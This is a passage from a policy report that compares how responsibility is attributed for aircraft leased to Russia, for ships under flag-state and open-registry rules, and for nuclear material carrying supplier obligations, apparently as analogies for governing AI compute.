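The lessors had little to gain from ICAO's findings, which could not get their planes back or compensate them. Many claimed on their insurance instead. Their policies had a "war risks" part and an "all risks" part, which covered everything else. The war-risks insurers would have to pay if the Russian government had caused the loss, and the all-risks insurers would have to pay if the Russian airlines had kept the planes for commercial reasons.

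On June 11, 2025, after a five-month trial, Mr Justice Butcher ruled in London on six claims covering 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, with a total insured value of more than $4.5 billion. According to the High Court's summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the lessors lost the aircraft on March 10, 2022, because of Russia's export ban, so the war-risks insurers were liable, and sanctions did not prevent them from paying. Bermuda did not ground the fleet until two days later, so for the court the loss came from Russia's control of its territory rather than from any change to the planes' certificates or registration.

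AerCap, the largest lessor, won just over $1 billion. It had sought about $2 billion under its all-risks cover, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets Lost* (2026). In March 2026 the Court of Appeal let the insurers challenge the ruling on every ground they had raised, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (2026). One ground is whether the lessors had lost the planes at all. The insurers argue that an aircraft is lost only if there is no more than a "mere chance" of recovering it, and that the judge should have considered whether the planes could be sold to the Russian side at market value.

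By 2025, Russian airlines had settled with foreign lessors over 204 of the 407 remaining leased planes, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026). These settlements may gradually resolve the double registration, because an owner who has been paid can ask Bermuda or Ireland to remove the aircraft from its register.

Insurers and lessors are still arguing over who bears the rest. Corry (2026) reported in *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London* that in May 2026 Chubb and Fidelis, two of the war-risks insurers, lost claims for about $340 million. Another London trial concerns whether lessors can claim directly from the reinsurers behind the Russian airlines' own policies. The reinsurers say that Russian law prevents this, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims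 Against Reinsurers*. These disputes are between companies and do not decide whether Russia owes another state anything.

### Did the arrangement fail?

One apparent reason the arrangement failed is that Russia had the planes. Most of the 147 aircraft in the London case were still carrying passengers in Russia in June 2025, according to 4 Pump Court (2025), a set of barristers' chambers. Russia's transport ministry now wants to extend until the end of 2028 the rules that let airlines keep leased aircraft. Bermuda could withdraw a certificate but could not remove an aircraft from a Moscow airport, and a domestic flight, such as one from Moscow to Novosibirsk, does not need another country's permission.

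But Article 83 bis divides the work of supervising an aircraft and does not protect anyone's possession of it. Russia's export ban would also have trapped a plane leased from Ireland if it had been on the Russian register all along. The seizure is therefore weak evidence against this way of attributing oversight.

The collapse of supervision is stronger evidence. From the spring of 2022, Bermuda was legally responsible for the planes but could not inspect them. Russia could inspect them but, in the view of most other governments, had no right to certify them. It is hard to tell how much safety suffered. Russia's 2025 paper gives an average of 1.6 accidents per million departures for 2020 to 2024, against 2.0 across ICAO's members, but Russia's average includes aircraft that were never leased from abroad and two years before the sanctions.

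There is also a good case that the arrangement worked. Other governments knew throughout which authority was responsible for each plane, and when the agreement broke down, the duties returned to Bermuda without negotiation. Bermuda acted within three weeks of the invasion, and any state where a listed aircraft landed had grounds to stop it from leaving. Russia evidently took that risk seriously. From March 8 it advised airlines with foreign-registered leased aircraft to suspend flights from abroad to Russia, according to the Government of Bermuda's *Impact of the Sanction Regime against Russia*. Meduza's figures imply that 108 of the original 515 leased planes were seized abroad, returned or bought out.

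Whether a plane was stopped depended on the country where it landed. Bermuda's government said that lessors had mixed success in recovering planes because some local authorities did not cooperate. The evidence before the Council includes five international flights after March 12 by planes with suspended certificates: three to Tajikistan, one to Kyrgyzstan and one from Sri Lanka. Tajikistan accepted those planes while its own airline Somon Air was flying under an Article 83 bis agreement with Bermuda, so it was almost certainly familiar with the system.

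The agreement kept responsibility clear but could not keep the planes under supervision. Responsibility was clear partly because Bermuda had been cautious and kept the duty to oversee airworthiness. If it had transferred that duty too, Russia would have been the lawful certifier when the sanctions began, and Bermuda would have had to end the agreement before it could ground any planes. The pressure on Russia came from its airlines' need to land in other countries. A government that seized a data center would not face that pressure, because the chips can serve customers abroad without being moved.

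## Ship registries: a nationality the owner can choose

Shipping has no equivalent of Article 83 bis. Oversight stays with the flag state, but the owner can choose from many flag states. A Greek company can register a tanker in Liberia, run it from Piraeus with a Filipino crew and sail it between Brazil and China. Liberia is then responsible for the tanker's safety, for working conditions on board and for what the ship does on the high seas, the waters that belong to no state.

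The main rules are in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which dates from 1982 and took effect in 1994.

### What a flag state has to do

Article 91 lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships and granting them its nationality. The state must give each ship documents that prove its right to fly the flag. The article also requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but it does not define the link or state a consequence if there is none.

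Under Article 92, a ship may sail under only one flag, and on the high seas it is normally subject only to that state's jurisdiction. It may not change flags during a voyage unless its ownership or registration has really changed. If a ship uses two flags as convenient, other governments can treat it as having no nationality. The Chicago Convention has no such penalty for an aircraft registered in two states.

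Article 94 sets out most of the flag state's duties. The state must keep effective control over its ships, including their paperwork, their technical condition and the way owners treat the crews. It must keep a register and make sure that a qualified surveyor examines each ship before registration and at intervals afterward. It must also check that the officers are competent and the crew is large enough, and hold an inquiry into serious accidents on the high seas. Most flag states leave the technical surveys to classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register that set standards for ships and inspect them, but the flag state remains responsible for the result.

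A government with clear grounds to believe that a flag state is neglecting a ship can report the facts to that state, which must investigate and, where appropriate, act. This is the usual remedy, because the convention does not let the reporting government take over supervision of the ship.

The flag state therefore does two of the four tasks of attribution, which are reporting and supervising, and much of a third, which is answering for a breach. Nobody does the fourth, counting ships against a limit. In 2015 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court that the convention created, gave an advisory opinion to a group of West African states on when a flag state must answer for illegal fishing by its ships in another state's waters. It said the flag state is liable only if it failed to take the measures that a diligent government would have taken to prevent the fishing.

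### Two tankers and the genuine link

ITLOS has twice ruled on whether a government may disregard a ship's flag because the ship has little connection to the flag state. Both cases involved small tankers that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa.

The *Saiga* flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean state. Its owner was a company in Cyprus, its manager was in Scotland, its charterer was in Switzerland, and its master and crew were Ukrainian. On October 27, 1997, it supplied three fishing vessels about 22 nautical miles from a Guinean island. A Guinean patrol boat attacked it the next morning. The officers fired live ammunition without warning, seriously injured two people on board and brought the ship to Conakry, where the authorities unloaded 4,941 tonnes of gas oil. A Guinean court convicted the master of smuggling and fined him more than 15 billion Guinean francs.

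Saint Vincent took the case to ITLOS, where Guinea objected that Saint Vincent had no standing. Guinea first argued that the *Saiga* was not registered when it was arrested, because its provisional certificate had expired in September and the permanent one was dated November 28, a month after the arrest. ITLOS's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 July 1999* (1999) reports that the tribunal treated nationality as a question of fact and rejected this argument. The tribunal relied on Saint Vincent's law, the ship's markings and papers, and the government's consistent conduct as flag state, and it noted that Guinea had not questioned the registration until October 1998.

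Guinea also argued that Saint Vincent had no genuine link with the *Saiga*. The tribunal held that the link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and does not give other states a test for challenging a registration. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether a link existed, though they added that Guinea's evidence had not disproved one.

Guinea's last objection was that many of the people who had suffered losses were not Vincentian. The tribunal answered that the convention treats a ship as a unit, so everything on it and everyone involved in its operation is linked to the flag state, whatever their nationality. Otherwise each sailor and cargo owner would have to persuade their own government to take up the claim. The tribunal also found that Guinea had no right to apply its customs laws where it had, and that it had used excessive force.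 It awarded Saint Vincent about $2.1 million.

In August 2009, Guinea-Bissau arrested the *Virginia G*, a Panamanian-flagged tanker, for refueling foreign fishing vessels in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls fishing. Guinea-Bissau also objected that Panama had no genuine link with the ship. In its judgment of April 14, 2014, ITLOS held that a genuine link is not a precondition for granting a ship nationality. After registration, the flag state must exercise effective jurisdiction and control over the ship, and the tribunal found that Panama had done so. The boarding and arrest were lawful, but Guinea-Bissau broke the convention by confiscating the ship and its fuel and by failing to notify Panama, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL).

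After these judgments, the genuine link describes what the flag state should do once it has registered a ship, and has little to do with who owns the ship or where the owner lives. A flag state that performs these duties badly is in breach of them, but the ship keeps its nationality.

*From flags of convenience to flags of deceit* challenges part of this position. It argues that lawyers have worried too much about whether distant registers can control foreign-owned ships and too little about whether they are willing to. If a flag state is unwilling and leaves its ships unsupervised, the article would let other governments refuse to recognize the flag in order to protect their own rights. A navy could then call any flag deceitful if it disliked the cargo, a danger the *Saiga* judgment guards against. But Saint Vincent and Panama both came to court to defend their ships, so neither case tested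 what happens when a flag state has genuinely registered a ship and then takes no interest in it.

### Why the 1986 convention never took effect

Governments had already tried to define the genuine link in a treaty. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, developing countries used UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, to press for an end to open registries, which accept owners with little or no other connection to the state. They hoped owners would then move ships and jobs to countries that could supply crews cheaply. Shipowning countries and the open registries resisted because both gained from the system.

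The result was a compromise, the United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships, adopted in Geneva on February 7, 1986. It required a flag state to have some of its own nationals among either the owners or the crews of its ships, but let the state choose which and left the shares largely to national law. The owner also needed a company, or at least a representative, in the flag state, so that the authorities had someone to hold to account.

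The convention needed at least 40 parties, together holding at least 25% of the world's tonnage, to enter into force. *Registration of Ships*, a summary from the International Association of Ports and Harbors, counted 14 ratifications by September 2012. *Convention des Nations Unies sur les conditions d'immatriculation des navires*, the United Nations' official treaty record, still lists it as not in force.

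*Legal Issues Concerning the UN Convention on the Conditions for Registration* (Lapa and Xhelilaj, 2017) describes the convention as reflecting differing aims and interests, which probably explains much of the indifference to it. Governments that wanted a strict link between ship and flag state got one that many open registries could meet with small changes, while governments that liked the old system had no reason to accept even that. The tonnage threshold for entry into force was a further obstacle, because small states could not meet it without some of the large registers that the convention was meant to restrain.

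No binding international rules govern how a state registers ships, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. IMO treaties set detailed standards for the ship itself, but each state decides which owners to accept and how carefully to check them.

### Where ships are registered and who owns them

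At the start of 2026, the world's merchant fleet could carry 2.5 billion dead weight tons (dwt), a measure of the cargo, fuel and stores that ships can hold. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* lists the largest registers and the largest owners.

| Largest registers | Million dwt | Largest owners | Million dwt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | Greece | 397 |
| Panama | 350 | China | 377 |
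| Marshall Islands | 318 | Japan | 243 |

No state appears in both halves of the table. (The ownership figures leave out ships under 1,000 gross tons, but those carry little.) The three largest registers hold about 45% of the world's capacity, and local companies own hardly any of it. With Singapore and Hong Kong, the top five hold 58%. UNCTAD's annual reviews have for years reported that roughly 70% of tonnage flies a flag other than its owner's.

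Greek companies own about a sixth of the world's shipping capacity, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* by ISL, a German institute for shipping economics. About 5,400 ships fly the Liberian flag. If governments had agreed to limit tonnage and counted each ship toward its flag state, Liberia would appear to be the world's greatest shipping power and Greece a minor one.

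### The dispute over open registries

The main objection to open registries is that they have an incentive to be lenient. They earn fees from owners who can move to another flag at little cost, so every inspection or rule gives some customers a reason to leave. Registries can also be businesses themselves. American companies in Virginia, for example, run both the Liberian and the Marshall Islands registries under contract. If companies could choose where to register rented compute, similar competition could draw it to a lenient state.

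The registered owner of a ship is often a company with no staff and no assets except the ship. A flag state that wants to fine the people behind the company may not know who they are, and their money is probably elsewhere. David Heindel of the International Transport Workers' Federation, which represents seafarers' unions, argues that the ambiguity over who controls a ship is "built into the business model". In remarks quoted in Chambers's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*, he adds that the industry profits from opacity and the worst flag states from leniency.

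Unions also point to abandoned crews, whom owners leave on board without pay or a way home. There were 409 such cases in 2025, 31% more than the year before, and they involved 6,264 seafarers, according to The Nautical Institute's *Legal Issues at the IMO*. These figures cover all flags, so they do not show that open registries are to blame.

Defenders of open registries point to their record. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, rates flag states each year on 19 criteria. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama each had at most one negative mark, as did Japan and Greece. But shipowners have an interest in that result, and a state can meet some of the criteria just by ratifying a treaty.

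Inspections by other governments are better evidence of a registry's quality. Liberia is on the white lists of the European and Asia-Pacific port inspection systems, which rank flags by how often inspectors detain their ships, according to Lloyd's List. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* reports that the Marshall Islands has received the US Coast Guard's quality award, QUALSHIP 21, for 22 years in a row, longer than any other register.

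Panama is a more mixed case. Under American pressure it has been removing tankers that carry sanctioned oil, and in August 2025 it announced that it would stop accepting tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old. The same article describes stricter screening, better inspections and a loss of about 5% of the register's gross tonnage. A large register can evidently give up some customers to protect its reputation, but a small one that depends on the ships Panama has rejected may not be able to.

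The largest open registries perform about as well on safety as the traditional maritime states, so the safety evidence gives little support for treating all open registries alike. Port inspection results are much weaker evidence that these registries know who really owns their ships, because inspectors check lifeboats and engine rooms and have little reason to look into shareholders.

### Bareboat charters: a second register for the user

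A bareboat charter is a lease of a ship without crew, much like a dry lease of an aircraft. Some states let the charterer fly a new flag for the length of the lease while the owner's title and the bank's mortgage stay in the original register.

Suppose a German company buys a container ship with a loan from a Hamburg bank, then leases it for five years to an operator that wants the Liberian flag. The owner and the bank must both consent to the change of flag. Germany then suspends the ship's right to fly the German flag but keeps the ship on its register, and Liberia registers the ship until the lease ends. The Liberian registration then lapses, and the ship can fly the German flag again.

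| Matter | Register that decides during the charter |
|---|---|
| Who owns the ship | Germany |
| Mortgages and their priority | Germany |
| Nationality and flag | Liberia |
| Safety, crew and working conditions | Liberia |
| Claims against a state that wrongly arrests the ship | Liberia |

The suspension makes this lawful because the ship, though entered in two registries, has only one nationality at a time, as Article 92 requires. Unlike an Article 83 bis agreement, bareboat registration transfers the ship's nationality, along with all the duties attached to it.

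The Hamburg bank gains the most from keeping the property records in Germany. If the operator stops paying, the bank can enforce its mortgage under the law it expected to apply when it made the loan, whichever flag the operator has chosen.

Governments took time to agree that the practice needed international rules. The 1986 convention would have let a state register a ship in the name of a bareboat charterer if the charterer met all the treaty's conditions. When a United Nations group drafted a treaty on ship mortgages a few years later, some delegations saw no need to mention the subject, while others wanted to clarify it because the practice was spreading. The resulting International Convention on Maritime Liens and Mortgages of 1993 requires the two registers to refer to each other and lets the flag change only if the mortgage holders agree or have been repaid. Few of the largest shipping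 states have joined it, so national law still mostly governs the practice.

The flag reflects the real user only to the extent that the second register checks who the user is, since the charterer may be a shell company set up to qualify for the flag. The flag also does not change under a time charter, in which the owner's crew sails the ship and the customer decides where it goes. Time charters are the more common way to rent a ship and are closer to renting chips in the cloud.

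### Inspection in port

Ships have to call at ports, and ports are part of a state's territory, so the port's authorities can inspect foreign ships. This is called port state control. Inspectors first check a ship's certificates and general condition, then inspect it in more detail if they find clear signs of trouble. If the defects are dangerous, they detain the ship until the owner repairs them. The main safety treaties also require port states to give no better treatment to ships from states that have not joined, so an owner cannot avoid the standards by choosing one of those flags.

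Regional agreements let ports divide up ship inspections and share the results. The Paris Memorandum covers most European coastal states and Canada, and the Tokyo Memorandum covers much of Asia and the Pacific. In recent years, authorities under the Paris Memorandum have detained ships in about 4% of their inspections.

Each agreement publishes an annual list that sorts flags into white, grey and black on the basis of three years of inspections. The Paris method starts from a yardstick of 7% and asks whether a flag's detentions differ from it by more than chance would explain. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are:

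0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N))

The square root is the expected standard deviation if every inspection had a 7% chance of ending in detention. The factor 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.5 corrects for detentions being whole numbers. With 1,000 inspections, the limits are about 56.2 and 83.8, so a flag with 56 or fewer detentions goes on the white list and one with 84 or more goes on the black list.

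Small registers have a harder time reaching the white list. With only 30 inspections, the lower limit is below zero, so a flag cannot qualify even if inspectors never detain one of its ships. A large register can qualify with a detention rate above the average of about 4%. A place on the white list is therefore good evidence that a flag is not among the worst, but it does not show that the flag is among the best.

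These lists affect owners because the Paris authorities use the flag's record, among other things, to decide how often to inspect a ship. They inspect high-risk ships every five or six months and low-risk ships as seldom as every three years. They can also ban a ship they have detained repeatedly. An owner who picks a poor flag to save on fees may lose the savings to delays, which gives registries a commercial reason to supervise properly.

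The system works best on ships that need to trade with countries that inspect strictly. A tanker that carries sanctioned oil between two friendly ports may never undergo a European inspection, so its flag's place on the Paris list will not reflect its condition.

### Boarding a ship without nationality

At sea, other governments have far fewer powers. A warship that meets a foreign merchant ship on the high seas may not normally board it without the flag state's permission. Article 110 makes exceptions where the warship has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorized broadcasting, that it has no nationality, or that it has the warship's own nationality and is hiding it.

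Under the article, the warship sends a boat under an officer's command to check the suspected ship's documents. If the officer is still suspicious then, the team may examine the ship further, with as much consideration as possible. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship has done nothing to justify it, the ship is due compensation for any loss.

Article 110 does not cover breaches of sanctions. A tanker validly registered in Panama keeps the protection of its flag even when it carries sanctioned oil, so a European navy that wants to board it has to ask Panama. The tanker loses that protection once Panama strikes it off the register.

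Lawyers disagree about what a navy may do after it confirms that a ship is stateless. Some governments hold that any state may then apply its laws to the ship, because no flag state can object. Others think that the boarding state needs some further connection, such as a danger to its coast. The convention permits the boarding but does not specify what the navy may do afterward.

### Ships that fly flags no state gave them

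An owner rejected by genuine registers can still forge a registration. The Democratic Republic of the Congo raised the problem with IMO in 2017, reporting that about 73 vessels were using its flag without permission and that some ships were fishing illegally in its waters, according to IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*. Reports about Fiji, Nauru, Samoa, Tanzania and several other states followed.

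Fraud can involve a forged certificate for a single ship or an entire fake registry that sells papers to many owners. *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together*, an IMO statement published by The Maritime Executive, describes operators who build convincing websites and pose as representatives of a real maritime administration. Some of the countries whose nationality these ships claimed did not run an international register.

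IMO keeps a public database that identifies each ship by a number that stays the same when its name or flag changes. When a government confirms that a ship is not on its register, the database shows the flag as false until the ship registers elsewhere. This depends on the government noticing the fraud and replying, which may take time in a small administration.

The IMO's database listed 529 ships flying false flags in April 2026 and 587 by late November, a rise of 11%, and almost 40 governments had reported misuse of their flags (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). The November count is about 0.5% of the world's roughly 116,000 merchant vessels. Part of the increase may come from better reporting.

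Fraudulent registration is much more common among tankers that evade sanctions, often called the shadow fleet. The maritime data company Windward found 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags in the first quarter of 2026, up from 285 in the previous quarter. It linked 88% of the 290 to Western sanctions and identified 20 fraudulent registries, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration*. Windward put the shadow fleet at more than 2,100 vessels. If all the sanctioned tankers with fraudulent flags belong to the shadow fleet, they make up about an eighth of it.

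In the first nine months of 2025, 113 falsely flagged ships carried about 11 million tonnes of oil worth $5.4 billion, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026). Many falsely flagged ships probably have nobody checking whether they are safe. Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting* reports that 356 of the 529 ships on IMO's list in the spring had no classification society.

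Sanctions and stricter registries have probably helped to create the market. Marina Civil's *The top registries and ship owning nations of the world*, which summarizes UNCTAD's 2025 review, reports that ships were changing flags faster after sanctions and that about 3% of world tonnage was under sanctions by May 2025. When Panama or another large registry removes a sanctioned tanker, the owner can scrap it, find a less demanding flag or buy false papers. Removing the ship protects the registry's reputation, but the ship often goes on trading with less supervision than before.

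IMO's Legal Committee approved guidelines on ship registration in April 2026, a year earlier than planned. Under the guidelines, which are not binding, registries should check owners and documents more carefully and keep better ownership records. Governments could not agree on whose sanctions lists a registry should check. According to The Nautical Institute, some delegations would accept only the UN's lists, which would leave out most of the tankers that Europe and the United States have sanctioned.

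European governments have meanwhile relied more on force. The research group CREA found that these governments' detentions of falsely flagged ships were starting to affect Russia's oil trade, according to The Maritime Executive's *Europe is Getting Results With Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships*. IMO's total still kept rising, but it covers all kinds of ships, not only those carrying Russian oil.

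The crackdown reached the Arabian Sea on December 1, 2026, when Operation ATALANTA, a European Union naval force that began as a mission against Somali pirates, boarded the tanker *Soufia 1* on suspicion that it had no nationality. The ship was already under EU sanctions, but the force relied on Article 110, which requires only reasonable grounds to doubt the flag. It was the operation's first boarding to verify a flag, Schuler reports. The boarding team inspected the ship's documents, and the force announced the next day that the *Soufia 1* was stateless. No government could then complain that the force had boarded one of its ships, or sue on behalf of the tanker, its crew and its cargo, as Saint Vincent had for the *Saiga*.

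## Nuclear obligations: a supplier's conditions that follow the material

Nuclear obligations give a supplier state a say over its exports for decades after they leave its territory. A shipowner can avoid a flag state's rules by moving the ship to another register, but a company that buys Australian uranium can't avoid Australia's conditions by moving the uranium. If the company sends it to France for enrichment and burns it in a reactor in Japan, the conditions still apply because Australia has agreed them with both governments. Uranium or plutonium that carries such an obligation is called Australian-obligated.

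### Why nobody traces the atoms

A mine ships its uranium as a powder called ore concentrate. A conversion plant turns the powder into uranium hexafluoride, which an enrichment plant can process as a gas. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors depend on, from 0.711% in natural uranium to at most about 5% in ordinary reactor fuel. The leftover material, called tails or depleted uranium, contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Another plant makes the enriched uranium into fuel. In the reactor, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel. Separated plutonium can go into new fuel or weapons.

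Few countries do all of this at home. *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), gives the example of a Japanese power company that buys Australian uranium, has it converted in Canada and enriched in France, turns it into fuel in Japan, and sends the spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing.

The world has few conversion and enrichment plants, so each handles uranium from many mines. The material mixes inside the plant, and nobody can sort the output by origin because uranium-235 atoms are identical. A supplier that insisted on tracing its own atoms would need a plant to process them separately, so suppliers track quantities instead. Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares this to banking, where depositors expect to be credited with the right sum but not to withdraw the same notes they paid in.

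### What an obligation contains

Australia exports uranium only to countries with which it has a nuclear cooperation agreement. The Australian Safeguards and Non-proliferation Office (ASNO), which keeps the accounts, lists 25 of these agreements, covering 43 countries and Taiwan, in *Australia's Uranium Export Policies*. The American equivalents are called 123 agreements, after the section of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that sets out what they must contain. The United States has more than 20 with individual countries and one with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, according to Kerr and Nikitin's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026).

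Both countries' agreements rely on safeguards, the accounting checks and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Their main conditions are similar.

| Condition | Australia's agreements | US 123 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | No weapons or other military use | No weapons or other military use |
| IAEA safeguards | Required, with a fallback if they lapse | Required, and safeguards on supplied items never expire |
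| Transfer to another country | Prior consent | Prior consent |
| Enrichment | Prior consent to reach 20% uranium-235 or more | Prior consent to any enrichment |
| Reprocessing | Prior consent | Prior consent |
| Security | International standards | Adequate protection, and approval of storage sites for plutonium and highly enriched uranium |
| After a breach | Removal of the material | Return on demand if the partner tests a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards |

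The 20% line matters because uranium enriched above it counts as highly enriched, and so as potentially usable in weapons. US law does not require partners to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether, although some experts want it to. The US has the right to demand material back only from partners outside the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

Military use needs a careful definition. Australia's definition covers nuclear explosives, naval reactors, depleted uranium munitions and the production of tritium for weapons. The *Agreement between the Government of Australia and the European Atomic Energy Community* (Euratom), published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2012), exempts power that a military base draws from the public grid and medical isotopes for a military hospital, because both uses would be hard to police.

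To place an obligation on material under the Euratom agreement, Australia notifies Euratom of the shipment in writing, and Euratom confirms in writing that it will hold the material under the agreement and that the recipient is authorized to have it. The conditions apply once the shipment enters Euratom's territory. Both sides therefore start with matching records, much as both states must approve an Article 83 bis agreement for ICAO's register.

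The obligation ends only if the material leaves Euratom's jurisdiction as the agreement allows, if it becomes unusable or practically irrecoverable, or if both sides agree to release it. Even ending the agreement would not release material already in Europe. The company holding the uranium has no part in these decisions, and it cannot remove the conditions by selling the uranium to another company.

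### Consent in advance

A supplier controls what happens to its material abroad mainly through consent rights. But if Australia had to decide separately on every transfer and every batch of spent fuel, power companies could not plan their fuel supply, so the Euratom agreement settles routine cases in advance.

Each side gives the other a list of third countries that may receive material without further consent. A transfer to any other country needs written consent. Australia has approved whole reprocessing programs in Euratom and Japan. European plants may separate Australian-obligated plutonium to produce energy or manage spent fuel, as long as they follow a program agreed between the two authorities. Any other peaceful use of the plutonium, including research, needs separate written conditions. Enrichment to 20% or more has no general permission, so both sides must consent in writing and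 state how the uranium may be used.

A supplier that has given advance consent to a program can still ask for a review, but it can no longer veto individual batches. Governments seem willing to give up that veto when they trust the partner's safeguards and expect many similar requests.

### Shares of a mixture

Two accounting rules determine which material carries an obligation after mixing. Equivalence means that when Australian-obligated uranium can no longer be distinguished from other uranium in a plant, the operator designates an equal quantity of the same kind of material as Australian-obligated. The operator may not substitute lower-quality material, such as natural or depleted uranium for enriched uranium. Proportionality means that when a plant or reactor processes a mixture, the obligated share of the output equals the obligated share of the input.

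Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, of which 250 kg is Australian-obligated. It produces fuel-grade uranium with 4.5% uranium-235 and leaves tails with 0.25%. Since no uranium disappears, the product and the tails together must weigh 1,000 kg and contain all the uranium-235 that went in. These two conditions fix the weight of the product:

product = 1,000 × (0.711 − 0.25) / (4.5 − 0.25) ≈ 108.5 kg

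The remaining 891.5 kg is tails. A quarter of the feed was Australian-obligated, so a quarter of each output is too.

| | Feed (kg) | Enriched product (kg) | Tails (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian-obligated | 250 | 27.1 | 222.9 |
| Other uranium | 750 | 81.4 | 668.6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 108.5 | 891.5 |

After enrichment, Australia's account still shows 250 kg of uranium, with the same amount of uranium-235 as before, about 1.78 kg. Without proportionality, the operator could have assigned Australia's conditions entirely to the much less useful tails and sold all the fuel free of them. Equivalence meant the operator did not have to identify the particular 27.1 kg of product that came from an Australian mine, which would have been impossible.

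The same shares apply to material that goes through the reactor. If the whole 108.5 kg becomes fuel and the spent fuel contains 1 kg of plutonium, 250 g of that plutonium is Australian-obligated, although no plutonium left Australia. The accounts no longer include the uranium that the reactor splits, because the fragments are useless for weapons.

Australia's actual balances show a similar pattern. At the end of 2023, ASNO was tracking 238,741 tonnes of material in other countries. About 63% of it was depleted uranium, roughly seven times the quantity of low-enriched uranium, compared with about eight times in the example.

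### Several obligations on one quantity

A quantity of nuclear material can carry conditions from more than one state because, according to ASNO's *Bilateral Safeguards*, it moves through several independent jurisdictions.

Suppose the plant in the example is in the United States and ships its 108.5 kg of product to South Korea. All of it becomes US-obligated because the United States exported it under a 123 agreement, and 27.1 kg also remains Australian-obligated. South Korea needs American consent to send any of the uranium to another country, and it also needs Australian consent for the 27.1 kg.

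Equipment can also create an obligation. Plutonium that forms in a US-supplied reactor is US-obligated even if the uranium came from elsewhere. If a country burned Australian uranium in such a reactor, the United States could set conditions for all of the resulting plutonium, and Australia could set them for the share that came from its uranium.

Different suppliers' totals therefore do not add up to the quantity of material in the world. In the South Korean example, American and Australian records add up to 135.6 kg, but only 108.5 kg exists. This double counting does no harm as long as each account is used to find out whose consent is needed. It would be a serious error in an agreement that limited quantities, just as three declarations of the same 30,000 chips would be.

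Overlapping obligations can also conflict. If one supplier allows what another forbids, the holder has to follow the stricter rule. Suppliers can reduce such conflicts by using the same terms. For example, Australia's agreement with India refers to the reprocessing conditions in India's agreement with the United States, according to *Mapping Australia in India’s Broader Uranium Strategy* from MP-IDSA, an Indian defense research institute. A supplier can also choose not to attach an obligation if it thinks IAEA safeguards are enough.

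### From Sydney to La Hague

Australia is also subject to another supplier's conditions. Its only reactor, OPAL, makes medical isotopes and runs on US-obligated fuel, so Australia needed US consent in 2025 to send used fuel to France for reprocessing.

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025), published in the US Federal Register on May 8, 2025, covers 186 spent fuel assemblies containing about 425 kg of US-obligated uranium. Of this, 47.7 kg was uranium-235, an enrichment of 11.22%. Fresh OPAL fuel is enriched to 19.75%, according to WNTI, which represents nuclear transport companies, so the reactor had used up much of the uranium-235. The assemblies also held 4 kg of US-obligated plutonium, which had formed in Australia and never been in the United States.

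A "subsequent arrangement" is an approval that the US government gives under an existing 123 agreement. This one involved the agreement with Australia, which required American consent before the fuel could leave, and the agreement with Euratom, under which American conditions would apply again when the fuel reached France. The Department of Energy had to determine that the transfer would not harm US security or significantly increase the risk of proliferation. It also had to report to two committees of Congress and wait until Congress had been in session for 15 days.

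The approval separates ownership from obligation. Orano, the French company that runs the plant at La Hague, will own any uranium and plutonium that the plant recovers. But because of conditions that the United States attached to the original fuel, the plutonium must go into fuel for civilian power plants in France or elsewhere in the European Union, or be disposed of on terms that the United States accepts.

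*Safe export of spent fuel*, an announcement by OPAL's operator, ANSTO, reports that the fuel left the site under police escort on September 3 and 4, bound for a purpose-built ship. Australia and Euratom can also place the fuel under their own agreement by exchanging the usual letters. It would then carry both Australian and American conditions in France.

### Who controls, inspects and answers

The United States could veto the shipment, but a second party guarded the fuel in Sydney and a third will run the plant at La Hague.

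The state where the material is located controls it. That state licenses the plant, guards it, keeps detailed records and reports the balances to each supplier. Governments regard security in particular as a national responsibility. In the South Korean example, Seoul supervises the fuel and sends separate reports on it to Washington and Canberra.

IAEA inspectors physically check that the material is there and that nobody has diverted it, but they do not check whose obligations it carries. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the IAEA cannot tell how much of the material in a plant is US-obligated. The IAEA also keeps what it learns about a country's inventory confidential unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The IAEA does not enforce the rules, and ASNO's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* describes it as a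 verification and reporting organization.

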